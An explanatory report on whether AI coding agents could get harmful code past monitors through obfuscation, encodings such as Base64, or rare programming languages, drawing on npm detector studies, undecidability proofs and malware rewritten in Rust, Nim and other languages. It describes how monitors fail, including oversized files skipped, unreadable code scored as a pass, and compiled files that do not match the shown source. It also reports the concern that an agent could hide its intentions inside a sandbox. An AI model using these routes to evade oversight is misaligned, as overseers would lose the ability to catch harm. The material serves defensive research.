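# Can AI agents evade code-reading monitors through obscure languages, encodings or obfuscation?

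## What a code-reading monitor does and what makes code hard to read

A code-reading monitor is a program or AI model that reads code, before or after it runs, and judges whether it is harmful. Antivirus scanners have done this for decades. There is now more code to monitor because AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and writing software, produce more than people can check. Programmers have long known how to write programs that run normally but are very hard to follow, and some programming languages are so rare that few people or AI models have practice reading them. Whether such code gets past a monitor depends on how the monitor works and how it handles code it can't interpret.

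### Where monitors read code

Software teams usually submit each change to a shared program as a "pull request", a bundle of edits that takes effect only after approval. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer reads every pull request, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) calls this reviewer an output monitor because it checks what an agent has produced, while other monitors check the agent's reasoning or actions. Most earlier automated reviewers saw little beyond the edited lines, but this one can search the whole codebase and execute code. With those two abilities, a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Much of what the reviewer finds is honest error, whereas the software company Datadog built a language-model system specifically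 to detect malicious pull requests, and then set out to extend it to software packages.

A package is ready-made code that a programmer installs instead of writing it from scratch. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the npm registry holds more than 3.57 million JavaScript packages and does little to vet publishers. When someone installs a package, npm automatically runs any installation scripts in it with that person's full privileges, so harmful code can act before the programmer uses the package. Monitors therefore scan new packages and updates in bulk.

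Other monitors supervise agents at work. OpenAI's coding agent runs in a sandbox, a contained environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. When the agent asks to do something outside those limits, a second agent approves or denies the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions. The reviewer never saw the 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox. Of the other 720, it approved 713 and denied 7. The team warns that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a dangerous request look innocent. OpenAI also reads agents' sessions after they end and passes suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Reading a session afterwards is too late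 to prevent a first harm, but it lets the monitor see the whole session.

### Signatures, rules, language models and test runs

Signature matching, the oldest method, compares a file with a list of patterns from known malware. It fails when a malware author makes every copy look different without changing what the code does. *Malware and Attack Technologies* (Lee, 2021) describes this practice as common.

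Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by applying rules. One rule might flag any program that launches other programs. A more demanding rule tracks data through a program and flags the program only if something sensitive, such as a stored password, reaches a network connection. Better rules cannot overcome all the limits of static analysis, because what a program does often depends on input that exists only when it runs, and theorists have proved that no general method can answer some questions about programs. Much malware is also "packed", meaning that its author has compressed and encrypted part of it, and a static tool finds only scrambled data in that part until the program unpacks itself.

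A language model reads the code as text and gives a verdict, often with an explanation. It can use clues that rules ignore, such as whether the code fits the package's stated purpose, but those clues are also a weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that models rely heavily on familiar patterns in names, formatting and code structure, all of which a programmer can change without changing what the program does.

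Dynamic analysis runs the code in a contained environment and observes what it does. As Lee notes, the method does not depend on the malware's format, and packed code is exposed once it unpacks. But a test run shows only the behaviour it triggers. Some malware waits for a certain date or file, and much of it checks for signs of a test environment and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless package versions. Five results show that the methods make different kinds of errors. Recall is the share of malicious packages that a tool flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

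| Tool | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Static rules that follow data | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| Packj (static) | Static rules that flag sensitive commands | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| Packj (trace) | Dynamic analysis | 95.5% | 56.8% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with retrieved examples of malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |

A tool that flagged every package would have had about 47% precision here, so the static version of Packj did barely better. The researchers attribute the spread in results to the fact that malicious and harmless packages use the same commands, which show what code can do but not what it is for. SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so the 49-point gap in their recall comes from how each tool uses the model. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own earlier suspicions and reads at most 20 files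 per package, while IntelGuard supplies known malware for comparison. When such a monitor misses malicious code, the miss is therefore weak evidence about what the underlying model can understand.

The figures mostly describe readable code, since 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique. They may also slightly favour GuardDog, because the researchers used it and one other scanner to find the suspicious spots that human experts then judged.

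### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. The classic definition comes from *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997) by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, who wanted to keep competitors from extracting trade secrets from Java programs. Under this definition, an obfuscating transformation must preserve the program's observable behaviour, meaning that whenever the original program finishes without an error, the new one must also finish and produce the same output. The new program may be slower or use more memory.

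Collberg and colleagues use "observable" to mean what the user experiences, so P′ may create files or send messages over the internet that P did not, provided the user never notices. That definition suits a company protecting its product, but a security monitor needs a stricter one because it should catch code that sends unnoticed messages to a stranger's server.

Researchers commonly sort obfuscation into three classes. Each would make different changes to a harmless function such as add_tax, which takes two numbers, price and tax, and returns price + tax.

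- **Layout** obfuscation changes the surface. The function becomes f, which receives a and b and returns a + b. The computer does the same work, but a reader no longer knows that the sum has to do with a bill. Deleting comments and indentation belongs here too.
- **Data-flow** obfuscation changes how the program stores or represents values. The function might receive a single list holding both numbers and add up its entries.
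- **Control-flow** obfuscation changes the route through the program. The function might first test a condition that is always true, which leaves the reader to work out that the alternative branch never runs.

Li and colleagues sort 19 techniques into these classes. The 1997 report also has a fourth class, preventive transformations, which target weaknesses in deobfuscation tools. Deobfuscation means recovering a readable account of what an obfuscated program does.

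Collberg and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much a transformation obscures a program, which they called potency. If E(P) is the complexity of P on some chosen scale, then

potency = E(P′) / E(P) − 1.

If the scale counts the points where a program branches, and obfuscation raises that count from 10 to 15, the potency is 15/10 − 1 = 0.5. The scales come from software engineering and approximate the effort a human reader needs. A language model may not struggle in the same places, so experiments have to measure the effect on models directly.

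People often have legitimate reasons to obfuscate code. Companies do it to protect products they sell, as the 1997 report proposed. Ordinary tools also produce code that is hard to read, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. For example, web developers routinely "bundle" many source files into one large file so that pages load faster.

### Rare languages, encodings and encryption

In their catalogue, Li and colleagues classify mixing two programming languages as layout obfuscation and re-encoding data as data-flow obfuscation. That makes sense for a list of ways to change a program, but the obstacles a monitor faces are different in kind.

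A monitor may struggle to read a tidy, well-commented program in a rare language, even if its author has hidden nothing. A rule-based scanner may have no rules for the language, and a language model may have seen few examples of it in training. Esoteric languages, made as puzzles or jokes with almost no practical use, are an extreme case because some are designed to be hard to read, however clearly the author tries to write.

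An encoding writes data in another form that anyone can reverse without a secret key. Base64, a common one, represents any data with a small set of ordinary characters and turns "foobar" into "Zm9vYmFy". *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), which defines Base64, warns that the encoding hides information visually but provides no "computational confidentiality", and mentions users who gave away passwords because they did not realise this. To read encoded text, a monitor only needs to recognise the encoding and reverse it.

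Without the key, even a perfect reader of code learns nothing from an encrypted part. However, a program has to decrypt its instructions before an ordinary computer can run them. Collberg and colleagues rejected encryption as protection for Java programs because, unless decryption and execution both happen inside special hardware, whoever controls the machine can intercept the decrypted code. Sometimes the key is in the same file as the encrypted text. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for normalisation, which means rewriting code into a simpler, standard form before the monitor reads it. The tool reverses Base64, and it also decrypts text when the file contains everything needed to do so.

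Real malware mixes these categories. Packing combines compression with encryption. In virtualisation, the obfuscator translates a program into an invented instruction set and ships it with an interpreter, so the result is both obfuscated and written in a language nobody else uses. The categories are still useful because experimental results for one may not hold for another. For example, a model that easily decodes Base64 may struggle to understand code in a rare language.

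### Four outcomes when code is hard to read

The simplest failure is that the monitor analyses harmful code but misreads it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe an obfuscated package that a language model judged was probably a legitimate commercial library for Google Ads. After their tool decoded the file, the same model found a function that sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address.

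In other cases the monitor never analyses the code because the file is too long. Language models read text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, often between 200,000 and 1,000,000. Obfuscation uses up that space quickly. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, a standard obfuscation tool expanded a one-line program that prints "Hello World!" from 6 tokens to 790. Some scanners skip files that do not fit, regardless of how well the model can read code.

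A monitor can also report that it cannot tell whether code is malicious. This is the correct answer for an encrypted block with no key, but many systems cannot record it because they turn the model's reply into a score and compare the score with a threshold. In its first verdict on the Google Ads package, the model wrote that "heavy obfuscation hinders auditability but does not indicate clear malicious intent". The scanner recorded a pass, although the obfuscation had kept the model from checking the code properly.

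Finally, a monitor may flag code because it is unreadable. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues gave three models an update that executed a heavily obfuscated string, which only printed "Hello, World!". All three models called the update malicious. In a live trial on popular packages, GPT-4o flagged two versions of a package whose obfuscated code only checked that customers had paid for premium features. A monitor that flags unreadable code will also catch real malware that is obfuscated, so an experiment that obfuscates only its harmful samples cannot show whether the monitor understood the code or flagged it for being unreadable.

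### Counting the errors

A false negative is harmful code that the monitor passes, and a false positive is harmless code that it flags. Coverage is the share of files that the monitor analyses. Suppose 100 files arrive, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor skips 20 because they are too long. Its coverage is then 80%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed and flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
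| Analysed and passed | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Skipped | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Coverage is 80%. If skipped files are let through, the monitor misses 4 of the 10 harmful files, a false negative rate of 40%, and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 10%. Counting only the analysed files would give 2 misses out of 8, or 25%, which makes the monitor look much better than it is. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues count skipped files as passed, arguing that nobody could check them all by hand at the scale of npm. Blocking every skipped file would cut the false negative rate to 20% but raise the false positive rate to 30%, because it would block 18 more harmless files.

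Real false positive rates can be far lower. Wyss and colleagues tested three models, and the best one flagged all 209 malicious samples and only 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates, a false positive rate of 0.4%. Only 23 of the 209 malicious samples were obfuscated, so the perfect detection score mainly reflects readable malware. Even a 0.4% rate would produce roughly 2,700 false alarms a month on npm, which receives about 674,300 updates a month according to an estimate the same researchers cite.

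That burden explains why the people who run monitors do not simply flag everything doubtful. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their pull-request reviewer miss somewhat more problems so that developers would keep trusting it. They want it to raise the findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C a cost. In words, a warning is worth giving when the damage it is likely to prevent outweighs the time someone spends checking it and the harm done if it is wrong. Code that nobody can read makes the checking slower, so on this reckoning a warning about it has to clear a higher bar, unless the possible damage is very large.

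## What has been proved about hiding a program's meaning

Mathematical proofs limit both what any monitor can learn from reading code, however capable its model, and how well an author can hide what a program does. Researchers proved most of these results long before AI agents wrote software. The results do not show that monitoring AI agents cannot work, although some writers now cite them as evidence for that claim.

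### No monitor can be right about every program

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can always finish and correctly answer, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does and not on how its text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, a scanner can always check whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but no scanner can decide for every program whether it deletes the user's files.

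Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem is about the outputs a program computes from its inputs, but harm is often a side effect, such as sending a message to a stranger's server. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeepers for AI agents, extends a closely related theorem to observable actions like this.

The computer scientist Fred Cohen reached a similar limit from the practical side. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether any program could recognise every computer virus, meaning every program that infects others with a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The answer is no, by what mathematicians call a diagonal argument:

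1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone could then write a program, here called Contrary, that runs the detector on Contrary itself.
3. Contrary does the opposite of what the detector answers. After "virus" it does nothing, and after "not a virus" it infects another program.
4. Both answers are therefore wrong, so the detector was not perfect after all.

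Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, mention a small gap in this argument. If the detector is itself a virus, it can correctly answer "virus". Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains the link simply by taking any program, confining its file changes to a disposable copy of the disk, and adding a virus that starts when the program finishes. The combination acts as a virus only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. The same reasoning rules out perfect detectors for password theft and almost any other behaviour.

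Neither proof involves obfuscation. Contrary could be a few well-commented lines in a popular language that a programmer would understand at once. The detector fails because the program's behaviour depends on the detector's answer, and a different detector could classify the same program correctly. Cohen accordingly held that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, although a virus can also be written to get around any particular detector.

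Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, found an exception to the reassuring half of that claim. They described a virus that rewrites part of itself as it spreads, and proved that no algorithm can detect even this one virus without error, although the analyst has a copy and understands it completely. They thought the practical effect was small, because the programs that make error-free detection impossible include near-copies of the virus that do not spread, and no user would object to a false alarm about those.

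The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a monitor could in principle simulate a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state, and so see everything it would do. But Evans points out that this is hopeless in practice because even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states. Other versions of these problems cap the malware's length or running time. Selçuk and colleagues report that several of these are solvable but NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, though typical cases may still be easy.

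### No obfuscator can hide everything about every program

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) disproved a strong form of the idea that an author can make code so obscure that the only useful thing left is to run it. Their paper, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first appeared in 2001. They called it "highly speculative" to infer that such obscurity is possible from the fact that no procedure can work out what every program does.

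An obfuscated program is a "virtual black box" if anything that someone can efficiently learn from its code, they could also learn just by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. No obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The proof uses two programs. The first, the vault, returns a secret answer when given a secret password, and returns 0 otherwise. The second, the checker, takes a program as input, runs it on the password, and reports whether it returns the secret answer.

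Someone who has the code of both programs can run the checker on the vault's code and get a "yes". This still works after both are obfuscated, because obfuscation doesn't change how they behave. Someone who can only send inputs has no vault code to give the checker, and would have to guess the password to tell the vault from a program that always returns 0. So however these two programs are obfuscated, their code reveals something that their inputs and outputs do not.

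Barak and colleagues used this to build a single program whose original source code anyone can recover in full from any working version. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and an extension covers obfuscated programs that only approximately match the original.

This result helps a monitor less than it might seem. The proof rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but it relies on a counterexample the researchers called "somewhat contrived", and it provides no way to deobfuscate an ordinary program. A particular piece of malware may still be extremely hard to read.

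Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals, one of which has become important in cryptography. Indistinguishability obfuscation applies to circuits, which are roughly programs with inputs of a fixed length and no open-ended loops. Let C₀ and C₁ be two circuits of the same size that give the same output for every input. An obfuscator iO meets the definition if no efficient test D can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

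|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≈ 0.

Here Pr is the probability that the test outputs 1, and "≈ 0" means that the difference becomes negligible as the security setting rises.

Suppose one programmer computes a bill as price + tax and another as tax + price. After indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody could tell which version was the original, but a reader might still find out that the program adds two numbers. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes an obfuscator that, given unlimited time, could search all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and always output the first in a fixed order. This would satisfy the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation, but it would also normalise the code perfectly, because every version of a function would come out in the same form. A harmful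 program and a harmless one do different things, so the definition does not by itself guarantee that a monitor will confuse them.

For years, cryptographers could build such obfuscators only by relying on new assumptions, and other cryptographers broke several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, replaced them with four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other purposes. If all four hold, indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for every polynomial-size circuit. The computation required grows at most polynomially with the program's size, but it can still be far too slow for real software.

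### A test on real scanners

An imperfect tool can do well on existing malware even when exact detection is impossible in general. Selçuk and colleagues describe a 2005 tool that compared programs with templates of malicious behaviour, such as mass mailing, and returned either "yes" or "don't know". Exact matching of this kind is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gets every case right. The tool still detected all 14 variants of two email worm families, but it missed all seven variants of a third family because of a limitation in the prototype.

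Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, examined how well static malware detectors perform against a malware author who knows how they work. They obfuscated three worms, checked that the worms still worked, and tested them against four commercial virus scanners and a research detector that looked for a malicious pattern of behaviour.

| Detector | Worms detected before obfuscation | Worms detected afterwards |
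|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ikarus | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| McAfee | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| AntiVir | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Research detector | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

McAfee and AntiVir made their remaining detections at least partly by matching signatures in the worms' stored data, so those detections are not evidence that either scanner could interpret the obfuscated instructions. The research detector failed partly because it relied on another tool to turn machine code into readable instructions, and that tool's output was full of errors.

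Moser and colleagues also designed a form of obfuscation that makes exact static analysis provably hard, because working out certain values in the program requires solving an NP-hard problem. This limits only exact answers, so an analyser can still mark such a value as unknown.

They argued from these results that static analysis alone might no longer be enough and that dynamic analysis is "a necessary complement". They reasoned that the computer has to carry out the instructions however strange they look, so most obfuscation loses its effect once the program runs. They did not test this by running a dynamic detector on the three worms. Malware that recognises a test environment could also behave harmlessly while in it.

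They considered flagging every program that shows signs of obfuscation, but thought it less promising because companies also obfuscate legitimate products. They did not measure how many false positives this would cause, because they did not test the detectors on harmless programs that had been obfuscated. Three worms are also a small sample, and all five detectors predate language models that read code.

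### A monitor that may answer "cannot tell"

Some researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions about AI from these theorems. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strictly containing an AI far more intelligent than any human would require an infeasible simulation. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to present-day agents and concludes that an agent allowed to write arbitrary programs cannot be governed by analysing those programs. But it accepts that several imperfect layers of defence can be safe enough for many uses.

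*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states the limit more exactly: no analysis of behaviour can be sound, complete and decidable at once. For a monitor, "sound" means that it never passes harmful code, "complete" that it passes all harmless code, and "decidable" that it always finishes. A monitor can be both sound and decidable if it is allowed to reject some harmless code.

A monitor can be designed to return one of three verdicts: "safe", "harmful" or "cannot tell". It returns "safe" only when it has established that a program is harmless, and "cannot tell" when it runs out of time. Only programs with the verdict "safe" may run. Someone trying to defeat this monitor could rewrite Contrary in two ways, which differ in what the program does when the verdict is "cannot tell".

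| Monitor's verdict | Contrary infects unless the verdict is "harmful" | Contrary infects only if the verdict is "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Wrong, and the program infects others | Wrong, and the program infects others |
| "Harmful" | Wrong, since the program would do nothing | Wrong, since the program would do nothing |
| "Cannot tell" | No error, and the monitor blocks a harmful program | No error, but the monitor blocks a harmless program |

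The third verdict removes the contradiction. In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) similarly allow a third answer to Cohen's program, although they still consider this kind of forecasting problematic.

A monitor that never passes a harmful program will block some harmless ones, and no improvement can eliminate these errors across all possible programs. If the monitor recognised every harmless program as safe, treating its other two verdicts as "harmful" would give a perfect detector, which cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* also covers gatekeepers that may abstain.

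How many harmless programs a safe gate must refuse depends on which programs people submit. A gate that refuses every program lets no harmful ones through. This amounts to the isolation that Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, called the only provably safe policy at the time. A less drastic gate might pass only programs that contain no commands for changing files, using the network or creating new code. A scanner can always apply that rule because it concerns the program's text, but the rule would block a great deal of useful software. Analysing behaviour can do better on restricted kinds of program. Bergstra and Ponse show that a test for forbidden actions always gives an answer when a program has a fixed, finite number of internal states.

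Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 programs, 10 of them harmful. It returns "cannot tell" for 50 harmless and 6 harmful programs, and judges the rest correctly. As with skipped files, the operator has to block those 56 or let them run. Blocking them gives a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 50/990, about 5%. Letting them run causes no false positives, but 6 of the 10 harmful programs get through. The theorems do not establish which policy is better. Some operators have a rule of rejecting unreadable code.

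An operator can also restrict what a program can do instead of predicting what it will do. *The Two Boundaries* objects that no runtime monitor can determine, for every program, whether the next action will break a rule. A sandbox avoids that problem by waiting until the program requests an action and then allowing or blocking it. Evans sees no theoretical reason such a defence could not be perfect. It is hard, though, to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop the harm without also stopping useful work. Cohen gave the example of a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

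The three-verdict monitor avoids the worst case only if it never returns "safe" without good grounds. A language model usually judges code without proving anything about it, so it can misinterpret a program and return "safe" with high confidence. Only experiments can show whether models detect when they have failed to understand code.

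## The same malware written in 39 programming languages

Antivirus companies faced malware in unfamiliar languages years before language models were used to check code. *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit* (Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues, 2025) tested antivirus products on the same two harmful programs written in 39 languages. On average, more than three-quarters of the products missed each version. But the products examined finished program files, whereas a monitor of AI agents usually reads source code, so whether the result applies to such a monitor depends on why the products failed.

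### Two payloads and 100 files

If a language has no compiler, a packager can combine the program and the software needed to run it into one file. Several of the 39 languages have more than one compiler or packager, and the researchers used 50 of these tools in all. With each tool they built two Windows files, one for each payload (the part of a malicious program that does the harm).

The command payload runs a well-known Windows command that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The shellcode payload loads shellcode, a short block of ready-made machine instructions, into memory and runs it. The researchers chose payloads that antivirus products normally recognise at once and did nothing to hide them. They uploaded all 100 files to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products.

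On average, 6% of the products flagged a file with the command payload, and 21.7% flagged a file with the shellcode payload. The results varied widely from file to file.

| Number of products that flagged the file | Files with the command payload | Files with the shellcode payload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 to 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 to 19 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 or more | 2 | 18 |

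The researchers report in their summary that 13 files with the command payload evaded every product, but their detailed results show 15. Some of the flags also meant little. One product labelled a non-Python program as Python malware, and another used a label known for appearing on harmless files.

Detection depended on the compiler as well as on how rare the language was. In C, the traditional language of malware, 4 to 22 products flagged the command payload and 21 to 51 flagged the shellcode payload, depending on the compiler. The researchers also looked up 399,043 malicious Windows files that other people had collected, and found that an unusual compiler lowered detection more than an unusual language did.

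The number of products that flagged a file also depended on its payload. One tool's command file was flagged by 26 of 68 products, the most of any command file, but only 2 of 71 flagged its shellcode file. With another tool, none of 70 products flagged the command file, but 25 of 69 flagged the shellcode file. A ranking of languages by how well they hide malware would therefore change with the compiler and the payload.

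These rates do not show how well antivirus products protect a real computer. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* warns against using the service to compare products. VirusTotal runs command-line versions, while the versions on customers' computers may also watch how programs behave. But antivirus companies often adjust the versions they supply to VirusTotal, sometimes making them more likely to flag a file. The study also included no harmless programs built with the same 50 tools, so it cannot show how often the products would have flagged an innocent file just because its compiler was unusual.

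### Why the signatures stopped matching

A signature is an exact pattern that a scanner looks for in a file. Rewriting a program in another language can remove that pattern without changing what the program does. Compilers differ in how they store text, arrange a program's functions and pass control between them. Many also add support code, for example to manage memory. Apostolopoulos and colleagues built files that each did one of two simple jobs, yet the number of functions per file ranged from 6 to more than 81,000.

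To see what had happened to the shellcode, the researchers wrote a script to search each file for the shellcode's bytes, and they checked the matches by hand. The medians below come from combining that search with their VirusTotal results.

| Where the shellcode bytes were | Files | Median number of products that flagged the file |
|---|---|---|
| In one unbroken run | 20 | 22 |
| In pieces with limited gaps | 12 | 11 |
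| In pieces far apart | 5 | 15 |
| The script could not find them | 13 | 3 |

The pattern supports the researchers' explanation that the products relied on strict signatures, which small changes in layout could defeat. In one exception, only 1 of 70 products flagged a file with unbroken shellcode, and in another, 32 of 69 flagged a file in which the script found nothing. The files also differed in size and complexity, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of layout.

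The researchers also ran capa, a free static analysis tool that looks for combinations of instructions and text that suggest a capability, such as running code from newly reserved memory. This method comes closer than strict signature matching to identifying what a program does, but capa recognised the shellcode payload in only 23 of the 50 files. It tended to fail on the same files as the antivirus products.

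A program compiled from C reserved memory and copied the shellcode there in five instructions. In a program compiled from a language that postpones each calculation until its result is needed, the same step took more than 100,000 instructions, most of them part of the language's own machinery. The compiler's output was about as hard to follow as deliberately obfuscated code, even though the programmer had not obfuscated anything.

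The researchers suggest that such complexity can also attract suspicion, because some products flag files that look strange. Their results give this little support. Of the 14 files built from the five languages they name as examples, 13 drew five flags or fewer.

### Malware authors who changed language

Malware authors were switching languages well before this experiment. BlackBerry's *Old Dogs New Tricks* (2021) examined Go, D, Nim and Rust, which were then uncommon in malware. The company chose them partly because its detection systems had found more malware written in them. Malware analysts were unfamiliar with these languages, but all four were well supported and had active communities of programmers.

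Malware in uncommon languages was still a small share of the total, according to IT World Canada's *Watch for malware using uncommon programming languages, says BlackBerry*. Many malware authors had rewritten only the first stage, a small program that unpacks and starts familiar malware. This is much less work than rewriting everything, and it changes the file that a scanner checks first. BlackBerry concluded that security products usually detected malicious techniques less often when the techniques appeared in a new language.

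Some criminal groups did rewrite whole programs. In 2022, IBM's threat researchers found a version of RansomExx, malware that encrypts victims' files and demands payment to restore them, that its developers had moved from C++ to Rust with few changes to what it did. No product on VirusTotal detected the sample for at least two weeks after its first upload, and only 14 of more than 60 detected it when IBM published its analysis. IBM suggested that lower detection may have been the main reason for the switch, but it gave no matching figure for the C++ version, so the size of the effect is unknown. IBM identified the file partly from the name "ransomexx2", which was still readable in traces of the developers' folder structure.

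Microsoft's *Hive ransomware gets upgrades in Rust* (2022) describes a similar move by another ransomware group, Hive, from Go to Rust. Microsoft found the new version because some of the key files Hive left on victims' disks had names without the usual ending. Few antivirus products detected the new samples, and none correctly identified them as Hive.

The new version of Hive changed more than the language. It also encrypted the text inside its program file, including the names of its options, and sometimes used different keys for the same text in different samples. This encryption alone could have defeated signatures based on the text. Hive's developers had also replaced their method of encrypting victims' files, and the new version reached VirusTotal four days after researchers in South Korea published a way to decrypt files encrypted with the old method. Neither Hive nor RansomExx therefore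 shows the effect of language as clearly as the controlled experiment does.

Rewriting malware used to take time and skill, which limited how often people did it. Language models have made it much faster and easier. *APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues at the security company Bitdefender, describes a Pakistan-based hacking group that used AI coding tools to produce new malware almost daily in Nim, Zig, Crystal and other languages, mainly to spy on the Indian government. The researchers say that each unfamiliar language "resets the detection baseline". The malware was poorly made. One program was meant to steal browser passwords but could not send them anywhere, because its developers had left a placeholder where the destination address belonged. The group compensated for such failures by using several programs at once, written in different languages, against most of the victims that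 Bitdefender identified.

### How defenders caught up

Part of the answer was better tools for analysts. For *Unveiling RIFT* (2025), Microsoft compiled C++ and Rust versions of a small program that downloads a file. The C++ version had fewer than 100 functions and was less than 20 kilobytes. The Rust version had almost 10,000 functions and was more than 3 megabytes, because Rust normally copies all the library code a program needs into the finished file. An analyst studying Rust malware has to find the few functions the attacker wrote among thousands of library functions.

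RIFT, the free tool that Microsoft released, does much of that sorting in three steps:

1. It reads traces in the file that identify the version of the Rust compiler and the libraries the author used.
2. It downloads the same compiler and libraries and makes signatures of their functions.
3. It labels every function in the malware that matches, so the analyst can concentrate on the rest.

Signatures help the defender here because they identify harmless code that the attacker had no reason to disguise. But they need an exact match, and the defender has to know the right versions. RIFT can also search for functions that are only similar, but this can take hours and produces more wrong labels. In the RALord ransomware, the signatures identified most of the library code in the main function. Cisco Talos' *Generating FLIRT signatures for Nim and other non-C programming languages* describes a project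 to automatically generate such signatures for Nim.

Tools of this kind appear only once a language is common enough in malware to justify the work. In README's *Hacking in tongues*, Christina Johns of the security company Red Canary says that analysts had far more tools for Go than a few years earlier. Her colleague Matt Graeber expects malware rewritten in another language to evade signatures only briefly, because antivirus companies quickly write new ones. The 39-language study gives some reason to doubt this. Many of its files had been on VirusTotal for more than a year, and a "surprising number" still escaped every product when the researchers scanned them again, even though VirusTotal passes missed malware on to antivirus companies. Those companies may have put more effort into malware that was attacking their customers than into test files.

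Defenders also watched what programs do. Ransomware has to change large numbers of files, whatever language it is written in. The Rust version of Hive also ran standard Windows commands to delete backups, and Microsoft's list of alerts for it includes deleted backups and suspicious changes to many files. According to IT World Canada, BlackBerry's report also recommended behavioural detection over existing signatures for malware that appears in several languages.

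Behavioural detection can flag mass encryption only after the ransomware has encrypted some files. It also isn't completely independent of language. Schipor and colleagues call behaviour the most durable way to identify malware, but say that many security products lack established behavioural signatures for Crystal and Zig. Programs in different languages manage memory and call the operating system differently, so a behavioural rule that depends on these details can fail just as a byte signature does. A rule about the final effect, such as the loss of all backups, is harder to avoid.

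### What carries over to a monitor that reads source code

The detection rates of 6% and 21.7% are weak evidence of how often a language model would miss the same malware in source form. Most of the difficulty came from compilers and packagers, which add thousands of functions that are not in the source code. The source of each test program was short, simple and unobfuscated, so a reader could have found the suspicious Windows command in any of the 39 languages without fully understanding the code around it. A monitor that reads for meaning also does not rely on two programs sharing a sequence of bytes.

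Antivirus products did worse on files unlike those their makers had studied. A language model might likewise do worse on rare programming languages, but this study tested no language models. The question is more pressing with AI agents than it was with human malware authors, because an agent can switch languages with almost no effort.

The result applies more directly when an agent delivers a compiled file, or downloads one and runs it. A monitor that reads only source code then has nothing to read. An agent could also show the monitor harmless source code but supply a file compiled from different code. Operators can prevent this by accepting only source code and compiling it themselves.

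The lesson about behaviour carries over with fewer reservations, because a sandbox can stop a program from deleting backups without identifying the language it was written in.

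## How language models cope with languages they have rarely seen

Language models learn programming languages from examples, rather than relying on signatures as antivirus products do, and some languages have very few examples. Most research on this problem tests whether models can write working programs in these languages. Much less tests whether they can read such programs, as a monitor must.

### Eighty problems in five esoteric languages

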